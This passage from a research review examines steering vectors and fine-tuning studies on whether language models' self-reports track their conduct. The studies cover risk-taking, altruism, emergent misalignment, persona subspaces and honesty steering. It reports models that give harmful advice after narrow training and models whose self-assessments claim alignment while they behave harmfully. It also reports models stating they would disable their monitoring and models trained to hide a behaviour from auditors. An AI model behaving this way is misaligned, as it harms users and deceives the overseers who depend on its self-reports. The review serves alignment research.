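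The descriptions may have been too weak to affect play at a strength of 1, so Kocielnik and colleagues raised the strength in steps to 8 for four of the five methods, again comparing each result with random directions at the same strength. The average behavioural effect of the two families stayed between 0 and 1.3 standard deviations. A few cells passed the threshold at higher strengths, but their effects had opposite signs. Qwen played the card game more cautiously under two of the bold directions from a strength of 2, while some models pumped the balloon more from a strength of 3.

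Even at a strength of 8, steering with a description was a fairly weak intervention compared with giving the models the same text as a system prompt. At that strength, one direction, built from descriptions of thrill-seekers, had only about a fifth of the prompt's effect on self-report and less than a tenth of the prompt's effect on behaviour. As prompts, descriptions of a person did shift play somewhat. Behaviour typically accounted for 15% of the combined movement in behaviour and self-report, compared with 51% for task instructions. The families therefore keep roughly the same order under the much stronger intervention, but it would be too strong to extend the finding of "no effect on behaviour" from these steering vectors to the descriptions themselves.

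Some of the self-report effects are less impressive than the table suggests. In one Big Five method, the text used to build the direction overlaps with BFI-44 items about as much as a control text made from the items themselves, so a high score there partly reflects the questionnaire's own vocabulary. The large DOSPERT figure for task instructions has a different weakness. On the other three measures, models that respond strongly to random directions also respond strongly to the nine methods, so it is reasonable to divide the methods' effects by the random-direction effects. On DOSPERT the two kinds of effect are almost unrelated, and Kocielnik and colleagues call pooled effects on it the weakest in the set.

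### Removing the shortcuts

Task instructions moved both outputs, so they looked like evidence of a shared disposition to take risks. But one of the instructions tells the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which is also a request for a large number. A model might turn over more cards because the vector favours large quantities, whatever it does to the model's attitude to risk. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by projection:

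1. They wrote twelve contrast sets for possible shortcuts. One contrasts an instruction always to turn over many cards with an instruction to turn over few. Others vary the number of books in a plain statement, the nouns used in the task, the format of a rating scale, or agreement with questionnaire items.
2. They computed a mean-difference direction from each set.
3. At each layer, they converted the twelve directions into perpendicular directions of length one that span the same space.
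4. They took the steering vector and subtracted its component along each of these.
5. They steered with what remained and divided the new swing by the original one. The result is the share of the effect that the direction retains.

If *v* is the steering vector and *q*₁ to *q*₁₂ are the perpendicular shortcut directions, the fourth step gives

*v*′ = *v* − Σᵢ (*v* · *q*ᵢ) *q*ᵢ

An example with two shortcuts shows why the third step matters. Suppose the steering vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the shortcuts are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The shortcuts overlap, so subtracting the steering vector's component along each one removes part of the first shortcut twice. The result is (−0.22, −0.29, 0.8), which still has a component along both. Making the shortcuts perpendicular replaces the second with (0, 1, 0). The steering vector's components along the two are then 0.6 and 0, and subtracting them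 leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which has no component along either shortcut.

After the subtraction, task instructions kept 32% of their behavioural effect (95% interval 18% to 47%), and own choices kept 74% (69% to 80%). What remained of the task instructions did not pass the threshold at any strength from 0.5 to 8. The 32% estimate depends on how one averages across models and methods, and a different weighting gives 14%, but the failure to pass the threshold does not depend on the averaging. Self-report was less sensitive to the subtraction. The three families that affect self-report all kept about two thirds of that effect.

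Further checks suggested that quantity was the main shortcut. Removing only the two quantity-instruction directions cut the behavioural effect of task instructions to 43%, while removing the direction for task nouns did not reduce it. Steering with the direction for turning over many cards also shifted behaviour in the card game by 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 1.9 for the order to take maximum risks.

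In one comparison, the subtraction shortened a task-instruction vector by 5% but reduced its effect on behaviour by 59%, so the loss of length does not explain the loss of effect. The component removed was √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, times the vector's original length. That component evidently affects the number of cards much more than the rest of the vector does.

Quantity may not be a shortcut, however. Taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards, so a vector that encodes a real risk-taking policy for this game might well include a component for choosing large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues they removed may express part of the intended policy. The 32% could then understate how much of the effect is related to risk. But the own-choice directions raise the card count even though they overlap with the quantity directions no more than expected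 by chance, so a vector can raise the count without relying much on this component.

The subtraction can also miss shortcuts for which nobody wrote a contrast set. The own-choice directions may contain one, because the boards on which a model would turn over many cards are presumably the favourable ones, with few loss cards or small penalties. The difference between the two groups of boards would then include how favourable the board is, which none of the twelve contrast sets varies. Steering along that difference might make the model represent a dangerous board as safe without increasing its tolerance for risk.

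### Perpendicular directions, shared computation

The directions that move behaviour have little in common with those that move self-report. With task instructions excluded, pairs of directions that move the same output had an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher than pairs that move different outputs. The researchers also tested how often randomly assigned labels would produce such a gap. With two behaviour methods and five self-report methods, only 21 assignments are possible, so the *p*-value cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048. Every model had exactly this minimum value, so the size of the gap is better evidence than its significance.

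Kocielnik and colleagues confirmed by projection that the overlap between the two groups hardly matters for steering. When they subtracted the self-report families from the own-choice vectors, the vectors kept 92% of their effect on behaviour. After the corresponding subtractions, task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and all of their effect on self-report. The researchers could also move behaviour and self-report in opposite directions by combining a direction that affects one with a direction that affects the other.

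Two vectors can be perpendicular where they enter the model and still depend on the same later steps. To look for this, the researchers used a more drastic removal procedure that left the steering vector intact but subtracted the unwanted components from the model's activations at every layer and token position. This also removes anything later layers would have added along those directions. The table compares the two procedures when the removed directions come from other families that move the same output.

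| Effect measured | Kept after removal from the vector | Kept after removal throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions on self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-report | 76% | 32% |

So the families depend on one another's directions during the computation more than the angles between them suggest. This dependence can also cross between behaviour and self-report: when the researchers removed the own-choice directions throughout the model, task instructions kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. They don't interpret this figure, but it is a reason not to describe self-report and behaviour as completely separate.

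Removing the shortcut directions throughout the model gives results that are hard to interpret, because it may impair the model's ability to answer. When the researchers removed all twelve this way, steering no longer moved self-report consistently, whereas removing twelve random directions left the steering effect intact. But removing the shortcut directions also shifted the answers of unsteered models. Those directions concern numbers, rating formats and agreement, all of which a model probably needs to turn any internal change into a rating from 1 to 5.

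Of the three explanations for the gap described earlier, separate representations for self-report and behaviour best fit the results of injecting vectors. The two could still share later processing, given the losses that occur when a direction is removed throughout the model.

### How far the result extends

The own-choice directions also do not capture a general willingness to take risks, even though they come from behaviour and move it strongly. When Kocielnik and colleagues applied the directions built from each task to the other task, the directions kept only 7% of their effect. One direction built from the balloon task moved choices in that task by 1.63 in log-odds and choices in the card game by 0.03. Using it to predict how an agent will invest money would therefore be no more justified than using a personality questionnaire.

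If the directions encode how favourable a particular board or balloon looks, that would explain why they fail to transfer. It would also explain why they don't change self-report, since misjudging a board need not change how the model describes its own appetite for risk. In that case, the experiment shows that descriptions of a person don't change how the model plays, but it doesn't show that a disposition to act riskily exists elsewhere in the model.

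The families also differ in where the researchers read the activations. They read task instructions and own choices at the point where the model is about to decide in the task, and most of the descriptions over neutral text. Those descriptions might have affected play if they had been read at the decision point too. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that task instructions read at the decision point still lose most of their behavioural effect once the shortcuts are gone. This shows that reading at the decision point is not enough to give a vector control over behaviour, but the position could still matter. Their prompting test answers the objection better, because it involves no reading position and still puts the families in a similar order.

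Each behavioural result concerns a single decision, stated in advance and read from answer probabilities, whereas a real agent acts over many steps and sees the result of each. Reading probabilities also assumes that the model was about to give a valid answer. In the card game, valid answers had a median of 98% of the probability, but in the balloon task they had about 4%, because the models rarely answer it with a bare number. The balloon results therefore compare answers in a form the models seldom use.

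Risk may also be an unusually hard case. Kocielnik and colleagues chose it because earlier prompting studies had most consistently failed to find a link between models' self-reports and behaviour on risk. They cite a large study of people in which risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but behavioural tasks correlated weakly with the questionnaires and with other tasks. A similar experiment on honesty could turn out differently, since the link there held even when self-report and behaviour were measured in separate conversations.

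### Gambles and risky words

An earlier steering experiment by a different group gives partial support. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B choose repeatedly between two gambles with prizes of 0, 50 or 100 dollars. After each choice, they kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a new random one. They mapped the model's preferences from how often it chose different gambles across 3,000 choices, then used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicts this map.

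Steering with that direction shifted the model's choices in four new gambles towards or away from the risky option. A mean-difference direction between words associated with risk and words associated with safety had little effect. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly found that choices, but not language about risk, gave a vector that shifts choices. But Zhu and colleagues also built a vector from the guaranteed amount of money the model said it would accept in place of each gamble, and this vector also shifted its choices. So the vector need not come from actual choices, as long as its source concerns the decision at hand.

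The two groups disagree about transfer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the altered preferences carry over to quite different tasks, including writing about risk and rating the riskiness of 150 real-world events, such as forging a signature. However, they picked the best layer separately for each outcome, and each layer has its own vector. The vectors from the model's choices worked best at layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for event ratings, so the two outcomes were moved most by different vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues steered the same layers for every outcome, which is a stricter test of whether one internal change affects different outcomes. Rating an event as dangerous is also a judgement about the event, which need not reveal anything about the model's own appetite for risk.

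### Forgiving words and cautious play

Sun and Zhang used their vectors to steer the model in games about money. Their results for altruism are the best evidence in this group of studies that a persona vector can change conduct. In the Dictator Game, the model receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Unsteered, Qwen 2.5-7B gave 15 dollars on average. With the altruism vector added at a strength of 3, it gave up to 55. Its justifications also changed, with the word "utility" appearing 1.5 times per response when they steered against altruism at the same strength, and almost never when they steered towards it.

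Steering against altruism was less reliable. It made the model slightly more selfish at strengths down to −2, but at more negative strengths the model offered more money in two of the games. A tester who reversed the vector to find out how selfish the model could become might therefore make it more generous.

The gap between words and conduct was clearer with the forgiveness vector. Sun and Zhang tested it in several games, including a Trust Game played after a betrayal. The experimenter triples whatever the model sends to the other player, who then decides how much to return, so sending a large sum to someone who has cheated before is a costly way to show forgiveness. With stronger steering, a language model judge rated the responses as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps and sent around 30 dollars. Without steering,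 it had tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and to stress what it might gain by investing. The model's choices also became less forgiving in a game about costly punishment and one about choosing a partner.

Incoherent text probably doesn't explain this reversal, since Sun and Zhang kept the steering strength at 3 or below, where responses remained mostly coherent. They found a similar pattern for altruism in the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay a player it has harmed. Between strengths of 0 and 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled while the payment rose by only half. This result can't be relied on, however, because at 5 the model's stated reasons no longer consistently matched its choices.

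The increase in giving is hard to reconcile with the risk experiment, in which every description-based direction failed, including a persona vector made in much the same way. The contrast sets may explain part of the difference. Sun and Zhang's moral dilemmas cover charitable giving and helping colleagues, so the responses used to derive the altruism vector probably include decisions about giving things away, which the Dictator Game also involves. Steering strength may also explain part of it. Sun and Zhang added up to three times the full difference between the groups at one layer, while Kocielnik and colleagues added one standard deviation at each of several layers. Kocielnik and colleagues tested every description-based method at higher strengths except the risk persona vector.

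Sun and Zhang used one small model for all the games. They used GPT-4.1-mini to filter the contrast sets, rate the responses and extract the decisions. GPT-4.1-mini's biases can affect the ratings more than the decisions, because reading a dollar amount from a response takes little judgement. A tester relying on the ratings alone would have concluded that the forgiveness vector worked in every game.

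## Fine-tuned models whose conduct and self-assessment can be compared

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves even when the training data contains nothing about the model itself. Betley and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with programming. This broad effect of narrow training is called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain it.

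These models make a good test case because fine-tuning has demonstrably changed their conduct, although the training examples contain no self-descriptions. By comparing them with the original model, researchers can test whether their self-assessment changed along with their conduct, and whether their internal directions reflect either change.

Researchers first have to establish that the harmful content caused the change, since any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a finding that harmless training data raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It therefore measures emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Such controls can matter a great deal. In the persona-subspace study, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned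 answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time with the educational framing.

### Self-assessment that follows training

The clearest evidence that self-assessment follows conduct comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code to try to restore their alignment.

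To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, drew ten answers to each and scored only the most harmful one. Each model also rated itself on six scales, such as good or evil and trusted or feared, in four ways: choosing a word, giving a number, picking a point on a graded scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits. The table gives averages over the three sizes, where 0 is the aligned end and 1 the misaligned end.

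| Training | Harmfulness | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment across all 15 models was 0.79. Most of the models' self-assessments tracked their conduct, although nothing in the training data described the models.

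Self-assessment matched conduct less closely after realignment on trivia. Harmfulness averaged 0.43 across the three models but was only 0.18 in the largest, so the two smaller models must have averaged about 0.56. Yet the average self-assessment of all three was only 0.14. An auditor who relied on these self-assessments would have concluded that the realignment had worked. The smallest code model also became slightly more harmful during its realignment, going from 0.21 to 0.23. Vaugrante and colleagues point out the gap in the smaller models, but still conclude that self-assessment tracks alignment. Their data support this conclusion better for the direction of a large change than for how much harm remains.

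### One vector for a habit and the report of it

A single internal change could alter both conduct and self-assessment. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested this on Gemma 3 12B, which they fine-tuned to choose either the risky option or the safe one in a variety of invented scenarios. The examples never said which option was risky, but the fine-tuned model could still identify itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

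Wang and colleagues confined the training to an adapter, a small set of added weights, in a single layer. They recorded what the adapter added to that layer's output at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the cosines between these 40 additions were close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter therefore moved the activations along a single line, whether or not the text concerned risk. They then discarded the adapter and trained one vector from scratch on the choices. Adding this vector produced the self-reports at least as well as fine-tuning did.

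This awareness vector is the best mechanistic evidence that one representation can underlie both conduct and self-report. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already has a concept of risk that it uses in many tasks, and that training finds a vector that activates it. But the conduct tested here is a choice between two options in an imagined scenario, which is close to stating a preference. Wang and colleagues also found that many of the output words closest to the adapter's vector for safe choices express caution or reduction, in several languages. A vector that makes such words more likely could change a self-report directly.

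The result also differs from the risk-taking experiment, where directions built from the model's own choices changed its play but not its self-description. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' vector had to fit many different scenarios, which would favour a general concept of risk, whereas each own-choice direction came from a single game.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the work to insecure code in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, a single trained vector led to accurate self-reports in 87% of responses, compared with 85% for an adapter. They describe this as recovering the behaviour, but they scored answers to questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and did not score any code written with the vector applied. The result therefore shows only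 that one vector is enough to produce the self-reports.

They also compared vectors for insecure code with vectors for risky choices in the same model. The cosines ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and a vector from one domain produced accurate self-reports in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. Removing the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors left at least 92% of the risk self-reports intact. The model therefore seems to have no general direction for reporting its own bad behaviour. A self-assessment direction computed from one kind of misconduct may miss another.

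Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model's self-descriptions can also affect its conduct. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, then collected the misaligned model's self-reports and used them as training data. The self-reports produced at least as much misalignment as the original data. Two of the four tests put the model in scenarios where it could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. The model had no tools, so these tests measured only what it wrote it would do. The finding still suggests that self-description and other behaviour are not completely separate.

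### Coherent and inverted personas

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that the link between a model's conduct and its self-assessment depends on the training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets of bad advice or bad code and tested each model on 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5, and answers rated above 3 counted as harmful.

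They then showed each model two descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it more closely resembled in its values, tendencies and typical behaviour. They ran each of the 150 items ten times. The descriptions drew on behaviour from the harm test; for example, one misaligned system considered gender equality unnecessary.

The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice identified with the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of runs. Weckauff and colleagues call these *coherent personas* because they gave harmful answers and also described themselves as misaligned. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, called *inverted personas*, also gave many harmful answers but chose the aligned system in every run. The table includes a replication on Llama 3.1 70B.

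| Training data | Qwen: identifies as misaligned | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer in ten runs | Llama: identifies as misaligned | Llama: claims its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 1% | 25% |
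| Security advice | 0% | 97% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% | 14% | 41% |

The last column comes from a test that showed each model its own answer beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The coherent Qwen models picked their own answer 88% to 99% of the time when it was harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its harmful ones. Weckauff and colleagues call this output recognition, but the alternative was always harmless when the real answer was harmful, and harmful when it was harmless. A model that tended to pick the harmless text would produce the insecure-code model's pattern without recognising anything. The test therefore confirms how the models describe themselves, but adds little evidence about whether they can recognise their own writing.

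The harm figures count a question as harmful if any of its ten answers was harmful, so they can overstate how often a model answers harmfully. If every answer had the same chance *p* of being harmful, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and a share of 65% would require a *p* of only about 10%. Questions differ, so the true average is higher, but the insecure-code model may still answer harmlessly most of the time. If so, its self-assessment was right that its typical behaviour resembled the aligned system's. This does not explain why the security model's self-assessments never identified it as misaligned. Its share of 97% requires an average chance of at least 30%, compared with at least 18% to 23% for the coherent models.

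A forced choice between two descriptions also hides partial changes, because a model whose self-assessment has moved only partly towards the misaligned end can still choose the aligned description every time. On the numerical self-assessment, the inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36 in the earlier study, which presented that score as evidence of self-awareness. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their labels suggest, since training on insecure code moved self-assessment part of the way towards the misaligned end in both.

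The distinction between the personas disappeared when the models were asked about a particular answer. Weckauff and colleagues had each model predict the judge's score for its answer, both before writing it and after seeing it. All six overestimated the harmfulness of their harmless answers and underestimated that of their harmful ones, as one would expect if they mostly guessed near the middle of the scale.

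In a further experiment, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, then on one of the three kinds of advice that produce coherent personas. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the advice alone, but their share of harmful answers was almost the same. Training on the consciousness examples after the advice lowered both measures.

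On Llama, the six models divided in the same way but less sharply. The inverted models gave fewer harmful answers than their Qwen counterparts and rated themselves as more misaligned, so the mismatch was smaller. Each model comes from a single training run with a fixed random seed, so the division into two groups of three needs to be tested with more runs and more domains. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the division recurred in a second model family. Weckauff and colleagues do not know which property of the data determines the pattern a model shows.

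Even the coherent models may have no insight into their own workings. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious assistant would both give malicious advice and describe itself as malicious. The persona would cause both behaviours, so the self-report would be accurate even if the model had not inspected itself. Inverted personas are harder to explain this way, because the same persona should have appeared in both tests.

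Tagade and colleagues propose instead that the training breaks up the model's ordinary character without installing a coherent new one. They asked eight misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Training on harmful data also reduced nearly all the models to chance at telling their own summaries from Claude's. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still answered "Who are you?" consistently and accurately, but its identity became unstable when the prompt also asked it to respond as a Python string. This account fits a model that presents itself as aligned on one kind of question and misbehaves on another. It fits less well with a model that identifies as misaligned in nearly every run, unless a model can be consistent about its values but not about who it is.

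### Directions for harmful answers and for self-assessment

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for the mismatch in the models' activations. At every eighth layer, they averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and computed two unit-length mean-difference directions. The harm direction, *d*(harm), points from answers in the harm test that the judge scored below 3 towards those scored 3 or above. The self-assessment direction, *d*(self), points from self-assessment answers below 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale towards those at or above 0.5. The cosine between the two directions was near zero in all six Qwen models.

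Weckauff and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes on the same activations. The harm probe's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 and was highest in the middle layers. The self-assessment probe's AUROC was above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. When they applied each probe to the other task, the results were noisy and varied between models, and no model showed reliable transfer across layers. They call the analysis preliminary, but conclude that the models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment independently, which would let a model do harm without reporting it.

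However, the cosine was also near zero in the coherent models, which behaved harmfully and assessed themselves as misaligned. Conduct and self-assessment can evidently agree even when their directions are perpendicular, so the angle can't explain why the inverted models differ.

The two directions also come from very different texts. An answer in the harm test is free text about a topic such as a social group or a dangerous activity. A self-assessment answer is a word, a number or a reply in a chosen language. Because the activations are averaged over the answer's tokens, *d*(self) may largely encode the difference between words like "good" and "evil", or between two languages. That would explain why the probe did so well as early as layer 8. The harm direction compares answers to different questions, so it may partly encode which topics provoke harmful answers. Two directions dominated by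 such features would be nearly perpendicular even if a single persona controlled both tasks. The change of format could also prevent a probe from transferring.

Near-zero cosine is the default in a space this large. Qwen 2.5 32B has 5,120 numbers per position, so two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.014. A low cosine shows only that the analysis found no overlap, and the mechanisms may still be shared. Directions for the same behaviour can also be nearly perpendicular, as Braun and colleagues found when they varied the question format. Similarly, Wang and colleagues used different random seeds to train several vectors to represent the same numerical function. The vectors all represented the function but had low cosines with one another.

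Sampling noise can lower a cosine further. The usual check is split-half reliability: divide the texts at random into two halves, compute the direction from each half and take the cosine between the results. Weckauff and colleagues do not report it. If two independent estimates of the first direction have an expected cosine of *r*₁, two estimates of the second have *r*₂, and the true directions have a cosine of *c*, then

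expected cosine ≈ *c*√(*r*₁*r*₂)

If the true cosine were 0.5 and both reliabilities were 0.1, the measured cosine would be about 0.05 and would look like no relation.

Comparing directions between models gives an indirect check on noise, and here it supports Weckauff and colleagues. The legal and security models' harm directions had a cosine of 0.81, and their self-assessment directions had a cosine of 0.89. Directions from two separately trained models would not have been so similar if they were mostly noise. If 0.81 and 0.89 are treated as reliabilities, a true cosine of 0.5 between a model's harm and self-assessment directions would have appeared as about 0.42, so noise probably doesn't explain the near-zero result in those two models. These reliabilities may be somewhat too high, because both models answered the same questions and accidental features of those questions would affect both.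 Agreement was poorer elsewhere. The self-assessment directions of the risky-finance and insecure-code models had a cosine of only 0.13, which could reflect either a real difference or an unreliable estimate.

Each direction is also derived from differences among one model's answers, so it does not show what fine-tuning changed. A more direct test would run the original and fine-tuned models on identical text and measure how far training shifts the activations along each direction. If the independent-encoding account is right, the activations should shift along both directions in coherent models and mainly along *d*(harm) in inverted models.

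Researchers could test for causation by steering, adding *d*(harm) while a model assesses itself and *d*(self) while it answers the harm questions, with random directions of the same length for comparison. Weckauff and colleagues did not steer with either direction. Even an accurate measurement of the angle between the directions would not settle the causal question, because nearly perpendicular vectors in the risk-taking experiment turned out to depend on some of the same later processing.

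### A persona subspace taken from the original model

Training experiments provide causal evidence that these analyses lack. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during fine-tuning, and broad misalignment did not appear. How the study derived those directions matters, because it used descriptions of a speaker and no examples of misaligned conduct. It proceeded as follows:

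1. The unmodified model answered a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. The model read that answer twice. One system prompt described the speaker as a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other described a cautious and helpful writer.
3. The study averaged the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracted one average from the other.
4. It repeated this with 12 questions and 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code.
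5. From the differences, it took the four perpendicular directions that best accounted for them. All combinations of these four directions make up the persona subspace.

The answer is identical in both readings, so the difference must come from telling the model who is speaking. The study computed a separate subspace for each domain, and the overlap between domains averaged 0.513, where 1 means identical and chance is below 0.001. It also built a comparison subspace from contrasts in style, such as formal and casual writing, and about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside it.

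In the main experiment, the study built the persona subspace separately at three layers and deleted it from the activations on every pass through the model during fine-tuning on bad advice. Without the deletion, 27.7% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. Deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions gave a rate of 27.5%, while deleting the persona subspace reduced it to zero. Injecting the persona subspace into the original model raised the share of misaligned answers, up to 45.4%, as the strength increased, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

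These results count against the strongest version of the self-description argument, because directions derived from descriptions of a person affected the advice and opinions that the model gave. The descriptions in the risk-taking experiment, by contrast, did not change how models played. This may be because the persona prompts describe someone who gives harmful guidance, which is what the judge scores, while a description of a thrill-seeker is less directly related to the outcome in the risk-taking experiment, a number of cards.

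It is less clear what the deletion removed. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. The deletion may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or its ability to learn from such data at all. The paper states that its results can't distinguish these possibilities from the removal of something specific to misalignment. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but probably carried less of the activations, so deleting it may have been a much milder intervention.

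The subspace also mattered more while misalignment was forming than afterwards. Deleting it from an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misaligned answers. Preventing the weight updates from writing along the same directions barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. Fine-tuning can evidently change how the model uses the subspace by altering weights that do not write to it directly.

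The study did not include self-assessment questions, so its findings fit either one persona that controls both conduct and self-assessment or a subspace that controls conduct alone. Its published misaligned models were fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, the three types of data that gave coherent personas in the larger Qwen. Repeating the deletion on models fine-tuned on legal or security advice, and adding the self-assessment questions, would show whether the same subspace also drives harmful answers in models that call themselves aligned.

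### When a misalignment direction tracks something else

A mean-difference direction can help researchers find misaligned behaviour even if it measures that behaviour poorly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) computed these directions in three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model, using 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They do not score models with the directions because these may also encode differences in content or style. Another reason for caution is that a single model, trained on bad medical advice, wrote all the answers.

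They used the direction to trace misalignment to particular attention heads. They copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the original and ranked the heads by how far each moved the activation towards the direction. To check the ranking, they replaced the top five heads in each misaligned model with those of the original model and judged newly generated answers. The misalignment rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, while replacing random sets of heads barely changed either rate. In the medical model it fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with an average of 33.5% for random sets. Because the conclusion is based on what the models wrote, it would hold even if the direction partly reflected style, but the test used only nine questions.

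*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) uses a much narrower measure of behaviour. Syed trained four small models on insecure code and counted an answer as misaligned if it contained stray code or referred to insecure programming. This measure includes harmless answers that have an unnecessary line of code and misses dangerous answers in plain prose. On 15 harmless questions, each model gave between five and seven answers that counted as misaligned.

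His direction was the average activation of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original model on the same prompts. Its reported accuracy of 99.6% therefore measures how well it tells the two models apart, not how well it separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Subtracting it while the models ran reduced the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51 out of 115. This is good evidence that the direction influences a habit learned from the training code. A judge would still have to read the answers to find out whether they had also become less harmful.

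## Directions used to move results on alignment tests

Tests that other researchers designed, with scoring unrelated to the contrast set, can give stronger evidence than Syed's count of stray code. A few directions have greatly changed results on such tests. A large effect shows that the direction matters to the score, but researchers may still have misnamed it, so it is worth checking what the contrast set varied.

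### Honesty steering

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* computed an honesty direction from 50 scenarios. In each, a system prompt gives the model a role and describes a failure it committed in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. Each system prompt has two versions, one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. The model wrote its own response under each version. The contrast set therefore consists of self-reports about a specific act whose facts are known, not about the model's character.

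The direction is the weight vector of a logistic regression classifier, not a mean difference. The two directions were close on Llama-3.3-70B, so the results for that model probably also apply to the mean difference. The directions differed more on Qwen3.6-27B.

The study used three steering methods. Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two methods use the classifier's threshold and leave a token unchanged if its projection is already on the honest side. Target steering moves every other token to a fixed projection well inside the honest group. Mirror steering moves each of those tokens by a multiple of its distance from the threshold, which is eight times the distance at the strength chosen for Llama. If the threshold is 2 and the target is 6, a token at 1.9 moves by 4.1 under target steering but only 0.8 under mirror steering at that strength.

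The study then applied the same direction to tests that were not used to derive it. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. In Among Us, two impostors must deceive the other players, called crewmates, and the study steered only the impostors. AuditBench gives an investigator agent a model trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. The last row of the table shows MASK results for a model fine-tuned on risky financial data. All figures are for Llama.

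| Test | No steering | Target steering | Mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK: honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us: crewmate wins | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench: hidden behaviours found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| MASK after risky-finance training | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

AuditBench's own honesty-steering tool found only 35% to 39% of the hidden behaviours, slightly fewer than an investigator found without steering. Two vectors both called honesty vectors can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. The study credits both its contrast set and its steering methods, but it changed them together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

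### What the honesty direction may encode

Because the direction worked on unseen tests, it can't depend only on the wording of the 50 scenarios. It also can't encode only the admission of a fault, since the gains on MASK were largest for questions about known or provided facts, where there is no fault to admit.

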